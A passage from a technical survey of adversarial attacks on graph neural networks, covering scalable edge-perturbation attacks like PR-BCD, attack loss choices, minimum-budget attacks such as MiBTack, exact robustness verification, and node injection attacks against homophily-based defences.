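    p ← project(p, Δ)                # values in [0, 1], sum at most Δ
    if t ≤ E_res:
        remove all pairs with p near 0 from I
        if that is less than half of I, remove the lowest half instead
        refill I with new random pairs, with p just above 0

restore the saved (I, p)
propose the Δ pairs with the largest p
propose further sets at random, taking each pair with probability p
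discard every set with more than Δ pairs
return A with the set of changes that gives the highest loss
```

The memory that the attack adds to the model's usual needs grows with $b$, not with the square of the number of nodes. However, most pairs never enter the block. The ogbn-arxiv graph has about 14 billion pairs, so a block of one million holds 0.007% of them, and even 500 blocks with no pairs in common would cover less than 4%. The attack still works because it needs enough harmful edges, not the single best set. Geisler and colleagues found that, on small graphs, accuracy after the attack was about the same over a wide range of block sizes. Block size mattered more on large graphs, where extra epochs could partly make up for a small block.

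They also built a greedy version, GR-BCD, which makes the changes with the largest gradients in each block. It is simpler, but it rarely reverses an early mistake. GOttack, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, groups nodes by their structural role and uses the groups to choose edge changes, rather than narrowing the search at random.

### Why cross-entropy wastes the budget

A global attacker wants to lower accuracy, but accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Many attacks therefore maximise cross-entropy, the loss used in training. This works for a single target, but Geisler and colleagues noticed that when thousands of nodes share one budget, cross-entropy could keep rising while accuracy barely fell.

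Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it keeps rising as a wrong prediction gets worse. Take three nodes in a two-class problem with margins of −3, 0.5 and 4. The first is already misclassified, the second is barely correct and the third is safely correct. If one edge change can lower one node's margin by 1, only the second node is worth attacking, because it is the only one that would become misclassified. The table gives each node's gradient, which is how fast the loss rises as that node's margin falls.

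| Node's margin | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner | Masked cross-entropy | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (already wrong) | 0.953 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 (barely correct) | 0.378 | 1 | 0.378 | 0.786 |
| 4 (safely correct) | 0.018 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.001 |

An attacker using cross-entropy picks the first node and gains nothing. The Carlini–Wagner loss, which comes from attacks on images, ignores misclassified nodes but treats the other two as equally good targets, so the attacker may waste the change on the safe one. Masked cross-entropy counts only correctly classified nodes and gets the choice right. So does the tanh margin:

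$$L_{\text{attack}}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{v\in T}\tanh\big(\max_{c\neq c^*}z_{v,c}-z_{v,c^*}\big)$$

where $T$ is the set of attacked nodes and $z_{v,c}$ is the model's score for class $c$ before softmax. The tanh function is flat at both ends, so the gradient is large only near the boundary between right and wrong.

Masked cross-entropy has a problem that appears only with PGD. Once a node is misclassified, its loss has zero gradient, but the projection keeps subtracting $\lambda$ from the edge changes that flipped it. Those changes shrink until the node is classified correctly again, and the cycle repeats. The tanh margin loss still has a gradient of 0.786 at a margin of −0.5, so the attack continues to move the node until it is well past the decision boundary.

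Geisler and colleagues compared the losses on an ordinary GCN on Cora ML, with a budget of 10% of the edges. Clean accuracy was 82.7%.

| Attack loss | Accuracy after greedy gradient attack | Accuracy after PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.6% | 72.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 70.9% | 75.1% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 64.1% | 73.6% |
| Tanh margin | 65.3% | 66.2% |

Replacing only the cross-entropy loss in projected gradient descent (PGD) raised the damage from 10.7 to 16.5 percentage points. A defence tested only against attacks that use cross-entropy could therefore look much stronger than it is.

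The tanh margin isn't always the best choice, though. When Geisler and colleagues tested a GNN with their Soft Median defence on the graphs PGD had altered, cross-entropy did slightly more damage, leaving accuracy at 74.5%, compared with 75.8% for the tanh margin. On ogbn-arxiv, a loss that puts more weight on confidently classified nodes worked better than the tanh margin at budgets above 7.5%. With that many changes, the attacker can target the harder nodes too.

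### The same problem in poisoning attacks

Metattack's original loss is cross-entropy on pseudo-labels, so it wastes changes in the same way. An earlier attack called GraD replaced the logarithm in cross-entropy with the plain probability. Peng and Xu go further with MetaDist, in which a "teacher" model trained on the clean graph provides a probability for every class instead of one fixed label. A "student" model trains on the altered graph, and the attacker maximises the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

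$$L_{\text{attack}}=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i\in U}\sum_c q_{i,c}\log\frac{q_{i,c}}{p_{i,c}}$$

Here $U$ is the set of unlabelled nodes, and $q$ and $p$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, respectively. The next table applies their gradient formulas to a two-class node where the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 95%. Each entry is the total size of the gradient with respect to the student's scores.

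| Student's probability for the correct class | Cross-entropy | GraD's loss | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 30% | 1.40 | 0.42 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.47 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Reverse KL is larger at 30% than at 50%, so it keeps pushing a node that has just become misclassified. This resembles the tanh margin and supports Peng and Xu's claim that the errors are harder to reverse. Their other argument, that larger gradients give a clearer signal, is weaker because the attacker picks the change with the largest gradient, and tripling every gradient would not change that choice.

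MetaDist also updates the teacher. A teacher trained only on the clean graph gives unreliable predictions on a heavily altered one, but a teacher retrained on the altered graph would match the student, leaving no divergence between them. Peng and Xu compromise by moving the teacher one small step along the student's training gradient in each round. They report that MetaDist beat earlier attacks on four datasets, including when the victim model had a defence.

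### What PR-BCD achieved in 2021

On Cora ML with a 10% budget, PR-BCD lowered the GCN's accuracy to 64.5%, slightly below the 66.2% that PGD reached with the full matrix. GR-BCD lowered it the most, to 62.2%. But PR-BCD was the stronger attack on PPRGo, a GNN that replaces repeated message passing with one weighted sum over each node's most relevant nodes. It lowered PPRGo's accuracy to 70.0%, compared with 72.6% for GR-BCD.

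The main advance was the ability to handle larger graphs. The table gives the memory needed to store one copy of the adjacency matrix, first with an entry for every pair of nodes and then with entries only for existing edges.

| Dataset | Nodes | All pairs | Existing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pubmed | 19,700 | 1.56 GB | 1.77 MB |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,300 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
| Products | 2.4 million | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |
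| Papers100M | 111 million | 49 PB | 32 GB |

Training a GCN on ogbn-arxiv and attacking it globally took less than two minutes. On Products, a network of items for sale, changing roughly 2% of the edges lowered accuracy to below 60%, about the level of an MLP. Papers100M was too large for a global attack, but PR-BCD could attack single nodes there with 11 GB of memory. With a budget equal to a quarter of the target's degree, it succeeded about 90% of the time against an undefended PPRGo.

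For single targets on Cora ML, PR-BCD was slightly stronger than Nettack on every model tested. A comparison with SGA suggests that this is because Nettack plans its attack on a linear surrogate instead of the victim model. SGA uses the same kind of surrogate. On ogbn-arxiv, with a budget of a quarter of the target's degree, PR-BCD fooled a GCN on 92% of targets and SGA on 58%. When the victim was itself a linear model, the figures were 91% and 83%. Most of the gap on the GCN therefore seems to come from the mismatch between the surrogate and the victim. The gap that remains on the linear model is probably because SGA searches only part of the graph.

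### LR-BCD: adding a limit at each node

LR-BCD, the attack by Gosch and colleagues with both a global and a local budget, keeps PR-BCD's random blocks and gradient steps but replaces the projection. An exact projection is hard to compute when every node has its own limit, so they treat it as a knapsack problem, where the goal is to fit the most valuable items into a bag with limited space. The attack goes through the candidate edge changes from most to least valuable and accepts each one that fits within the remaining global budget and the remaining local budgets of the two nodes involved.

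Suppose the global budget is 2, each node allows one change, and the final values are 0.9 for $v$–$a$, 0.8 for $v$–$b$ and 0.4 for $c$–$d$. PR-BCD's highest-value set is $v$–$a$ and $v$–$b$. LR-BCD accepts $v$–$a$, skips $v$–$b$ because $v$ has already used its one change, and accepts $c$–$d$. Sorting takes time proportional to $b\log b$, so the method still works on large graphs.

The table shows a GCN's accuracy under each attack when the test nodes were absent during training. LR-BCD could change at most half of a node's degree.

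| Dataset | Clean | PR-BCD, 10% | LR-BCD, 10% | PR-BCD, 25% | LR-BCD, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 72.0% | 51.7% | 54.7% | 38.0% | 45.3% |
| Cora | 79.9% | 59.1% | 60.8% | 44.1% | 47.9% |
| Cora ML | 82.5% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 38.0% | 48.5% |
| Pubmed | 77.4% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 39.3% | 52.8% |

With a 10% budget, the local limit reduces the damage by 6.4 points on Pubmed and by at most 3 points on the other datasets. The differences on Citeseer and Cora ML are no larger than about the standard errors. Even with the limit, every GCN loses at least 17 points at this budget, so the damage doesn't depend on rewriting whole neighbourhoods. With a 25% budget, the limit matters much more on most of the datasets.

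These budgets are percentages of the attacked nodes' edges, whereas Geisler and colleagues used percentages of all the edges in the graph, so the results aren't directly comparable.

### Combining poisoning with evasion

An attacker who can edit a public graph before training can often edit it again afterwards. *Poisoning × Evasion* (Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann, 2023) splits one budget equally between poisoning, which changes the graph before training, and evasion, which changes it afterwards. In the sequential attack, the attacker poisons the graph and then runs an evasion attack on the trained model. In the joint attack, every poisoning step includes a simulated evasion attack, so the attacker looks for changes that make the trained model easier to fool. Both attacks use PR-BCD, and their poisoning stage follows the same principle as Meta-PGD, a poisoning version of PGD.

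The table gives some of their results for a budget of 5% of the edges. GAT is a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

| Model and dataset | Clean | Evasion | Poisoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora, transductive | 78% | 41% | 46% | 35% |
| GCN, Cora, inductive | 75% | 42% | 68% | 30% |
| GCN, Pubmed, transductive | 78% | 41% | 12% | 3% |
| GAT, Cora, transductive | 69% | 22% | 48% | 29% |
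| GAT, Citeseer, inductive | 68% | 37% | 64% | 56% |

Random guessing among Pubmed's three classes would score about 33%, so an accuracy of 3% means that the GCN learned systematically wrong associations. Only 60 of Pubmed's 19,717 nodes had training labels, and Erdogan and colleagues suggest that the attacker can disrupt the flow of information from those few nodes to the rest of the graph. An evasion attack can't do this because the model has already learned from the clean graph. The attacker also has to spread the changes over nearly 2,000 test nodes.

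The combined attack was always stronger than poisoning alone, but evasion alone beat it on both GAT rows. An ideal combined attack would do at least as well as evasion alone, because the attacker could spend the whole budget on evasion. The equal split is therefore a poor choice for some models, and a tester should vary it. The combined column also has a small advantage because it reports the better of the two combined attacks.

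### Attacking graph transformers

Gradient attacks need a model that accepts partial edges. A GCN does, because an edge of weight 0.3 contributes 0.3 times as much as a full edge. Graph transformers often can't accept them, because each node can attend to every other node, linked or not, and much of the information about edges enters through positional encodings, which describe a node's place in the graph. Partial edges can give a node a degree of 2.3, for example, but Graphormer looks up a learned vector for each node's degree and has vectors only for whole numbers.

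Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, built smooth substitutes for five graph transformers and attacked them with PR-BCD. A substitute has to give the same output as the real model on any ordinary, unweighted graph, vary continuously between such graphs, and need little extra time or memory. When fractional edge weights give a node a degree of 2.3, the substitute mixes 70% of the vector for degree 2 with 30% of the vector for degree 3. For shortest paths, an edge of weight $p$ gets length $1/p$, so weaker edges are longer. The model SAN uses eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph. The gradients of these eigenvectors are unstable, so Foth and colleagues use a standard approximation of how eigenvectors respond to small changes in the matrix.

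One study tested fake-news detectors on trees of retweets. The attacker added existing users from other trees as new retweeters, so each altered graph was still a valid tree with realistic features. Changing 2% of the edges halved the accuracy of some models, and an ordinary GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers. On CLUSTER, a set of artificial graphs, the transformers instead withstood small-budget attacks better than the message-passing models.

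SAN looked surprisingly robust on the fake-news data, but this could partly reflect a weak attack. On another dataset, Reddit Threads, changes designed against a GCN harmed SAN more than the attack built for it, so the eigenvector approximation may be giving poor gradients. Foth and colleagues suggest testing a new model on graphs altered by attacks on other transformers before designing an attack specifically for it. Generating several such attacks takes a lot of computation, but the best of them sometimes did more damage than the attack designed for the model.

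### Where gradients mislead

Treating edges as partial creates a relaxation gap, meaning a change can look better or worse during the attack than it is once the whole edge is added or removed. Suppose a hidden value in a GCN is −0.3 before ReLU, and adding an edge would raise it by 1. ReLU outputs 0 for all negative numbers, so the gradient at the clean graph is 0 and the edge looks useless, even though adding the whole edge would raise the output to 0.7.

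The error can also go the other way. If two nodes each have one neighbour, then $\tilde d=2$ for both. In a GCN layer, a whole new edge from the target $v$ to one of them has weight $1/\sqrt{3(\tilde d_v+1)}$. Two half-edges, one to each node, use the same budget but have a total weight of $1/\sqrt{2.5(\tilde d_v+1)}$, which is about 10% more. PGD may therefore spread its budget over half-edges, which no real graph can contain, and lose some of the damage when they are converted to whole edges. Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring this error. The attack is judged only by the model's accuracy on the final graph, where every edge is whole.

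Gradients also measure the effect of each change separately, so an attack that relies on them can miss changes that work only in combination. Suppose an attacker wants harmful data from node $w$ to reach $v$ through a neutral node $u$, and neither $v$–$u$ nor $u$–$w$ exists yet. If we ignore normalisation, the effect on $v$ after two layers is proportional to $p_{vu}\,p_{uw}$. When both values are 0, both gradients are 0, although adding the two edges together would do the damage. Nettack computes exact scores but has the same problem, because it also evaluates one change at a time. PR-BCD starts its values just above 0, so the gradients are nonzero but tiny, and both pairs have to be in the block at once. A direct edge from $v$ to $w$ would avoid the problem, but the attacker may not be able to create one, for example if $v$'s owner would reject the request.

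The opposite problem is redundancy. If either of two edges would flip the same node's prediction, both have large gradients, and an attack that makes several changes per step may choose both and waste one. Metattack avoids this by recomputing its gradients after every change, and PGD can lower the second edge's weight as the node moves past the boundary. Attacks that use only the model's outputs, such as EvA, have no relaxation gap because they test complete sets of whole edges, but they must find good sets without gradients.

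## Finding the fewest edge changes that flip a prediction

A fixed budget is too small for some nodes and too large for others. In the toy example, the prediction for the node with two neighbours flips after four changes. An attacker with a budget of three fails, and one with a budget of ten makes six unnecessary changes, which make the attack easier to notice. A minimum-budget attack searches for the smallest set of changes that flips each node's prediction. The size of that set is the node's robustness, so the attack also identifies the weakest nodes.

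Zhang and colleagues formulated this problem in 2023 for a white-box evasion attack in which every changed edge touches the target $v$. Let $a_v$ be the target's row of the adjacency matrix, and let $\delta$ have a 1 for each node whose edge to $v$ the attacker adds or removes. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta\in\{0,1\}^n}\|\delta\|_0 \quad\text{subject to}\quad m(a'_v)<-\gamma, \qquad a'_v=a_v+(1-2a_v)\odot\delta$$

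The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so each 1 in $\delta$ adds a missing edge or removes an existing one. The function $m$ is the margin, here the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. $\gamma$ sets how far past the decision boundary the node must go. It is normally 0, so any misclassification is enough.

This is harder than the fixed-budget problem. PGD can easily project a set of changes back into a budget, but no simple formula projects them onto the graphs that fool a GNN. Zhang and colleagues say that running a fixed-budget attack at many budgets for every node would take too long. A greedy attack such as Nettack can keep adding changes until the prediction flips, but it can't undo a poor early choice.

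### How MiBTack adjusts the budget

MiBTack starts with a budget of one edge. In each iteration, it takes one PGD step under the current budget $\Delta$, then raises or lowers the budget. The step moves $\delta$ in the direction that lowers the margin and projects it back:

$$\tilde\delta=\delta-\alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad g=\nabla_\delta\, m(a'_v),\qquad \delta\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}(\tilde\delta-\mu)$$

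Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mu$ is the $(\Delta+1)$-th largest entry of $\tilde\delta$. (Zhang and colleagues print a plus sign before the gradient and write the constraint as $m<\gamma$, but both signs have to be negative for the attack to work as they describe.)

Ordinary PGD limits the sum of the entries, whereas MiBTack's projection limits how many are above zero. In the PGD example, the values were 1.4, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1, and the budget was 2. The third-largest value is 0.6. Subtracting this from every value and then clipping gives 0.8, 0.3, 0, 0 and 0. Ordinary PGD left three nonzero entries, but MiBTack leaves two, so it can turn each of them into a whole change without going over budget.

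MiBTack then tests the model on the graph with whole edges. The result determines the next budget:

$$\Delta\leftarrow\begin{cases}\min\big(\Delta-1,\;(1-\beta)\Delta\big) & \text{if the attack succeeds}\\ \max\big(\Delta+1,\;(1+\beta)\Delta\big) & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

The experiments use $\beta=0.1$, so the budget changes by one edge when it is below ten and by 10% when it is above ten. In the toy example, budgets of 1, 2 and 3 fail and a budget of 4 succeeds. The budget then alternates between 3 and 4.

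One failure doesn't prove that a budget is too small, because $\delta$ may not yet contain the best edges. MiBTack therefore continues for up to 800 iterations after it first reaches the boundary, and saves the smallest set of changes that works. During this phase, it gradually reduces $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to dampen the swings. The results settled within 200 iterations and were stable for starting values of $\beta$ between 0.005 and 1. The choice of $\alpha$ mattered more, since the attack failed to converge on a good set with large steps and barely changed the graph with very small ones.

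The direction in which an attack starts also matters when there are more than two classes. The margin compares the correct class only with the strongest wrong class, which may not be the one that needs the fewest edge changes to reach. For one node in Cora, the GCN gave the correct class a probability of 85.7%, and the two strongest wrong classes 5.5% and 3.6%. The second of these could be as easy to reach as the first, but an attack that starts towards the first tends to keep going that way. MiBTack therefore tries a one-edge attack towards each wrong class and starts towards the class for which this lowers the margin most. Running a full minimum-budget attack towards every class would be more accurate but much slower.

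### How many changes the targets needed

Zhang and colleagues attacked 250 randomly chosen test nodes in the largest connected component of each of four networks: Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and Polblogs, a network of US political blogs. The target models were a GCN, SGC (a GCN without the nonlinear functions between layers) and APPNP, which preserves more of each node's own features as it spreads information along the edges.

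The table gives the total number of edge changes that MiBTack, Nettack and FGA each made across all 250 targets. FGA follows the gradient and changes one edge at a time. Nettack and FGA are both greedy, and each continued until the target was misclassified.

| Dataset | Model | FGA | Nettack | MiBTack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 384 | 357 | 330 |
| Cora | SGC | 437 | 443 | 385 |
| Cora | APPNP | 683 | 679 | 507 |
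| Citeseer | GCN | 484 | 438 | 444 |
| Polblogs | GCN | 2,038 | 2,011 | 1,961 |
| Polblogs | SGC | 3,518 | 3,660 | 3,328 |
| Polblogs | APPNP | 5,619 | 5,739 | 5,494 |
| Pubmed | GCN | 357 | 354 | 348 |
| Pubmed | SGC | 368 | 359 | 364 |
| Pubmed | APPNP | 529 | 514 | 527 |

MiBTack needed the fewest changes in seven of these ten cases, and Nettack needed slightly fewer in the other three. On average, MiBTack needed about 60 fewer changes than the better greedy attack, or roughly one fewer for every four targets. Most of that difference comes from APPNP on Cora and from SGC and APPNP on Polblogs. The gaps on Pubmed are small enough that another sample of targets could reverse them.

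MiBTack saved the largest number of edge changes on Polblogs, where Zhang and colleagues write that it improved most. They suggest that greedy errors accumulate there because each node needs many changes. As a percentage, however, the saving on Polblogs was smaller, between 2% and 5%, compared with 25% for APPNP on Cora.

An ablation of MiBTack measured how much each part contributed. On Cora's GCN, replacing the adjustable PGD with a greedy search raised the total number of edge changes from 330 to 385. Keeping the PGD but dropping the search for a first direction gave 364, which is worse than Nettack's 357. The adjustable budget alone therefore doesn't explain MiBTack's lead over Nettack on Cora. On Polblogs, the search for a first direction saved six changes, even though there are only two classes and so only one wrong class to choose. That small gain must come from something other than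 the choice of class, such as starting with one edge already changed.

Setting the budget to the target's degree worked poorly for the fixed-budget attacks, which made too many changes for weak nodes and too few for strong ones. Against APPNP on Cora, PGD made 777 changes and left 25.6% of the targets correctly classified, while PR-BCD made 796 and left 10.0%. MiBTack flipped every target with 507 changes.

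### Robustness, degree and confidence

The 330 changes for the GCN on Cora average 1.3 per target. If every target needed at least one change, then at least 170 of the 250 were flipped by a single edge change. Nettack's original budget of a node's degree plus two would allow about 1,500 changes for 250 nodes of average degree.

Zhang and colleagues plotted robustness against degree on Cora and Citeseer and found that nodes with more neighbours usually needed more changes. But many nodes fell well below the trend line and flipped after fewer changes than half their number of neighbours. Degree also seems to explain most of the difference in robustness between Polblogs and Cora. Flipping a GCN's prediction took an average of 7.8 changes on Polblogs, six times as many as on Cora, but the average Polblogs node has 27 edges and the average Cora node has 4. The number of changes divided by the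 mean degree is 0.29 for Polblogs, 0.32 for Cora and 0.31 for Pubmed, but 0.51 for Citeseer.

Zhang and colleagues sorted nodes by robustness into ten equal groups and compared the GCN's accuracy with its average confidence, the probability it gave to the predicted class. Both rose with robustness. The model was overconfident in the least robust groups, whose nodes are easiest to attack, and underconfident in the more robust ones.

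High confidence is therefore a poor sign that a node is safe. The link between robustness and accuracy is less surprising and may partly follow from the definition, since a node that the model already misclassifies needs no edge changes. The groups are also less distinct than they sound, because when most nodes need only one or two changes, sorting them into ten groups puts many equally robust nodes in different groups.

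A global attacker can use these differences between nodes to decide how to divide its budget. *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack* (2023) identifies nodes whose predictions flip after they gain one false neighbour, and measures what share of a global attack's budget is spent on them. Existing attacks could be improved, so the paper proposes one that accounts for each node's robustness.

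### When the model changes after the attack

A minimum-budget attack moves a node only just past the decision boundary, so a small change in the model, such as one caused by retraining on the altered graph, could restore the correct prediction. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.20, which forces a larger error. On Cora and Citeseer, accuracy on the targets after retraining was close to zero and generally fell as $\gamma$ rose, but the attack had to change more edges.

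The attacks lost more of their effect against defences. JacGCN removes edges between nodes with very different features before classifying the nodes. It uses Jaccard similarity, which for two papers is the number of words they share divided by the number that occur in either. Two papers with 20 words each and one in common score 1/39, or 0.026, which is below the experiments' threshold of 0.03, so JacGCN would delete the edge between them. When Zhang and colleagues transferred attacks designed for an ordinary GCN to JacGCN on Cora, accuracy on the targets rose from 0 to about 70%. Nettack and FGA also lost much of their effect, so stopping just past the boundary can't be the only reason for the loss.

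The protection largely disappeared once the attacker knew about the defence. Against JacGCN, Zhang and colleagues restricted MiBTack to edges that would pass the similarity filter. Against RGCN, which gives less weight to neighbours with uncertain representations, they computed the gradients on RGCN itself. Accuracy on the targets dropped sharply, in some cases to 0, with only slightly more changes than before. A minimum measured on an undefended model therefore has to be measured again on a defended one, using an attack designed for that defence.

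### An upper bound on the true minimum

If an attack flips a node's prediction with three changes, the node's robustness is at most three, but a better attack might need only two. On Citeseer, MiBTack needed 444 changes to flip all the GCN's targets and Nettack needed 438, so MiBTack missed the minimum on at least one node. A tester can run several attacks and keep the smallest successful set of changes for each node. Even then, MiBTack may miss a smaller set elsewhere in the neighbourhood because it changes only edges at the target.

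A weak attack can give a bound far above the true minimum. Even an accurate high number isn't always good, because the model may be over-robust, meaning that it keeps its prediction after the edge changes have altered the node's correct label. Gosch and colleagues found over-robustness in every GNN they tested on synthetic graphs.

Only an exact method can establish the minimum number of changes. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) defines a node's robustness radius as the largest budget at which no allowed set of changes alters its prediction, so the minimum is one more than this radius. The paper shows that the underlying decision problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

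The tool Roblight treats each edge that the attacker may change as undecided. It first checks the possible graph closest to the original, then calculates bounds on the model's outputs over all the possible graphs. If neither step settles whether the attacker can flip the prediction, it picks one undecided edge and repeats the checks with that edge present and with it absent. In the worst case, the number of graphs doubles with every undecided edge, so 20 edges give over a million.

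Lu and colleagues allowed five minutes per node. They say exact verification is still limited to very small GNNs, such as those with three layers. Roblight supports combining neighbours by sum, mean or maximum, but not by the GCN's degree weights, so it can't directly check the MiBTack results.

Most recent progress on the minimum seems to have come from exact methods like this one. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (2024) also searches a tree of edge decisions, and *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) covers changes to both edges and features. No paper from 2024 to 2026 appears to report an attack that finds smaller sets of edges than MiBTack. Newer attacks often keep a fixed budget. Examples include the targeted evasion attack in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph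 Adversarial Attacks* (2025) and the feature attack in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026).

On models small enough to run both, an exact verifier can check whether a minimum-budget attack has found the true minimum. If the attack flips a node's prediction with $k$ edge changes and the verifier proves that no set of $k-1$ or fewer can, the minimum is exactly $k$. If the verifier runs out of time, $k$ is still an upper bound.

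## Injecting new nodes

MiBTack and the attacks before it change edges between existing nodes, which an outsider often can't do. In a node injection attack, the attacker instead adds new nodes, such as fake accounts, and chooses their features and edges. This extra freedom makes injection more harmful to an undefended model but also easier to filter out.

### Nodes, edges and features

Suppose the attacker adds $m$ nodes. The altered graph is

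$$A'=\begin{pmatrix}A & B\\ B^\top & O\end{pmatrix},\qquad X'=\begin{pmatrix}X\\ X_{\text{inj}}\end{pmatrix}$$

where $B$ holds the edges between existing and new nodes, $O$ holds the edges among the new nodes, and $X_{\text{inj}}$ holds their features. The blocks $A$ and $X$ don't change. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, limit the attacker in three ways:

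$$m\le\Delta,\qquad 1\le d_w\le b,\qquad x_{\min}\le X'_{wj}\le x_{\max}$$

for every injected node $w$ and every feature $j$. The first two conditions cap the number of new nodes and the number of edges at each. In the third, $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest numbers anywhere in $X$. This is a loose limit, because the attacker may give a feature a value that it never takes in any real node, provided that some other feature reaches it.

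A budget that counts only nodes can make an attack sound smaller than it is. On Cora, Chen and colleagues inject 60 nodes, or 2.2% of the graph. Each may have up to 20 edges, when the average Cora node has about four, so the attacker can add 1,200 edges, or 23% of the original number. (For ogbn-arxiv, they list 1,500 injected nodes, but the percentages they give match 1,200.)

The attacker has to choose features and edges together. In the toy example, where the model outputs the sign of the mean feature, an injected node with feature −4 flips a target whose neighbours are all at +1. Linking the same node to a target that the model already classifies as negative strengthens that prediction. Flipping both targets takes two injected nodes with features of opposite sign.

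An injected node's influence also depends on how many edges it has. In a GCN, an injected node with $b$ edges influences each neighbour with a weight proportional to $1/\sqrt{b+1}$, which is 0.71 for one edge and 0.22 for twenty. A node linked to twenty targets therefore has 31% as much influence on each target as a node linked to one, but about six times as much in total.

### What free features add

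The toy example shows where the advantage over edge changes comes from. For a target with $d$ neighbours, all at +1, an edge attack needs $d+2$ changes to bring the sum of $d+1$ below zero. If injected features can lie anywhere between $-F$ and $F$, each new node can lower the sum by $F$, and the attacker needs

$$\left\lfloor\frac{d+1}{F}\right\rfloor+1$$

new nodes. For a target with twenty neighbours, this is 22 nodes if $F=1$, 6 if $F=4$, and a single node if $F=22$. With $F=1$, injection needs exactly as many nodes as an edge attack needs changes. All of the advantage in this example comes from features that no existing node has.

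When nodes have more than one feature, injecting a node gives the attacker an advantage over changing edges, even if each feature must stay within its normal range. The attacker can give the new node any combination of features the limits allow, whereas an edge attack can only link the target to existing nodes, and none of those might have the most harmful combination.

### The first methods

Early attacks searched this larger space in different ways. NIPA (2020) is a poisoning attack that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. It chooses the new nodes' edges and labels one after another, and derives their features from the labels. AFGSM (2020) uses approximate gradients instead and runs on larger graphs. G-NIA (2021) injects a single node, and trains a generator that can produce one for any new target without a new optimisation. TDGIA (2021)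 first picks the existing nodes whose predicted labels look easiest to change, then adjusts the injected features to do the most damage. TDGIA became the usual baseline for later attacks.

### Why injection can do more harm than edge changes

Chen and colleagues show how an attacker on a linear GNN with fixed parameters can replace any added edge with an injected node that has the same effect. Instead of joining $u$ to $v$, the attacker injects a node $w$ and links it to both.

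For one layer, the calculation is short. Let $\tilde d_u$ be the degree of $u$ plus one, as before. The new edge $u$–$v$ would add the first quantity below to the representation of $u$, while the injected node, which has two edges, adds the second:

$$\frac{x_v}{\sqrt{(\tilde d_v+1)(\tilde d_u+1)}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{x_w}{\sqrt{3\,(\tilde d_u+1)}}$$

They are equal when

$$x_w=\sqrt{\frac{3}{\tilde d_v+1}}\;x_v$$

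If $v$ has at least one edge, the factor in front is at most 1, so $x_w$ is a scaled-down copy of $x_v$ and stays within the allowed range. If $v$ has five edges, the factor is 0.65, so the attacker matches the edge attack without using the full range. Giving $w$ the same features as $v$ would then raise the effect by 53%, and optimising the features could raise it further. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to any number of layers and conclude that the best injection attack does at least as much damage as the best edge attack with the same budget.

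The budget counts one injected node as equal to one changed edge, although each injected node in this construction has two edges. An attacker limited by the number of edges could make only half as many replacements. The construction also needs features that can be scaled down by any factor. If features record which words occur in a paper, $0.65\,x_v$ isn't a valid feature row, so the proof doesn't cover an attacker who has to write a real paper. In experiments without a defence, however, injection did consistently more damage than edge changes.

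### Why dropping dissimilar neighbours stops it

The features that do the most harm are usually very unlike the target's. To push a node away from its class, the attacker makes the injected features point away from that class, and in a homophilic graph this also means away from the target and most of its neighbours. Chen and colleagues measure the effect with a node's feature homophily:

$$h_u=\cos\Big(x_u,\ \sum_{j\in N(u)}\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_u d_j}}\Big)$$

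where $N(u)$ is the set of neighbours of $u$, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. In a simplified case where a node's features depend only on its class, they prove that every gradient step on an injected node's features lowers its similarity to the target. On real graphs, injection produced a visible group of nodes with far lower homophily than any in the original, while edge changes shifted the distribution only slightly.

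A defender can use this difference. GNNGuard removes edges between dissimilar nodes and weights the remaining neighbours by similarity. Chen and colleagues call such methods homophily defenders and built two faster ones, which in most cases drop an edge when the similarity is below about 0.1. On Cora, an ordinary GCN averaged 36.6% accuracy across all the attacks, while an MLP averaged 61.8%. GNNGuard averaged 65.0%, and the better of the two new defenders averaged 66.6%.

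The same paper offers a proof that, with a similarity filter, injection is no more harmful than the edge attack it replaces. The proof is incomplete because it excludes as unlikely the case where the injected edges and the original attack's edges both pass the filter. An attacker who knows about the filter would aim for that case.

### Restoring the attack with a homophily constraint

Chen and colleagues then add a term to the attack that rewards similarity. Their harmonious adversarial objective (HAO) is

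$$\max_{B,\,O,\,X_{\text{inj}}}\; L_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A',X'),y\big)+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{w}h_w$$

where the sum runs over the injected nodes and $\lambda$ sets how much similarity counts. The homophily $h_w$ has a gradient with respect to the features, so the attacker can optimise both terms at once.

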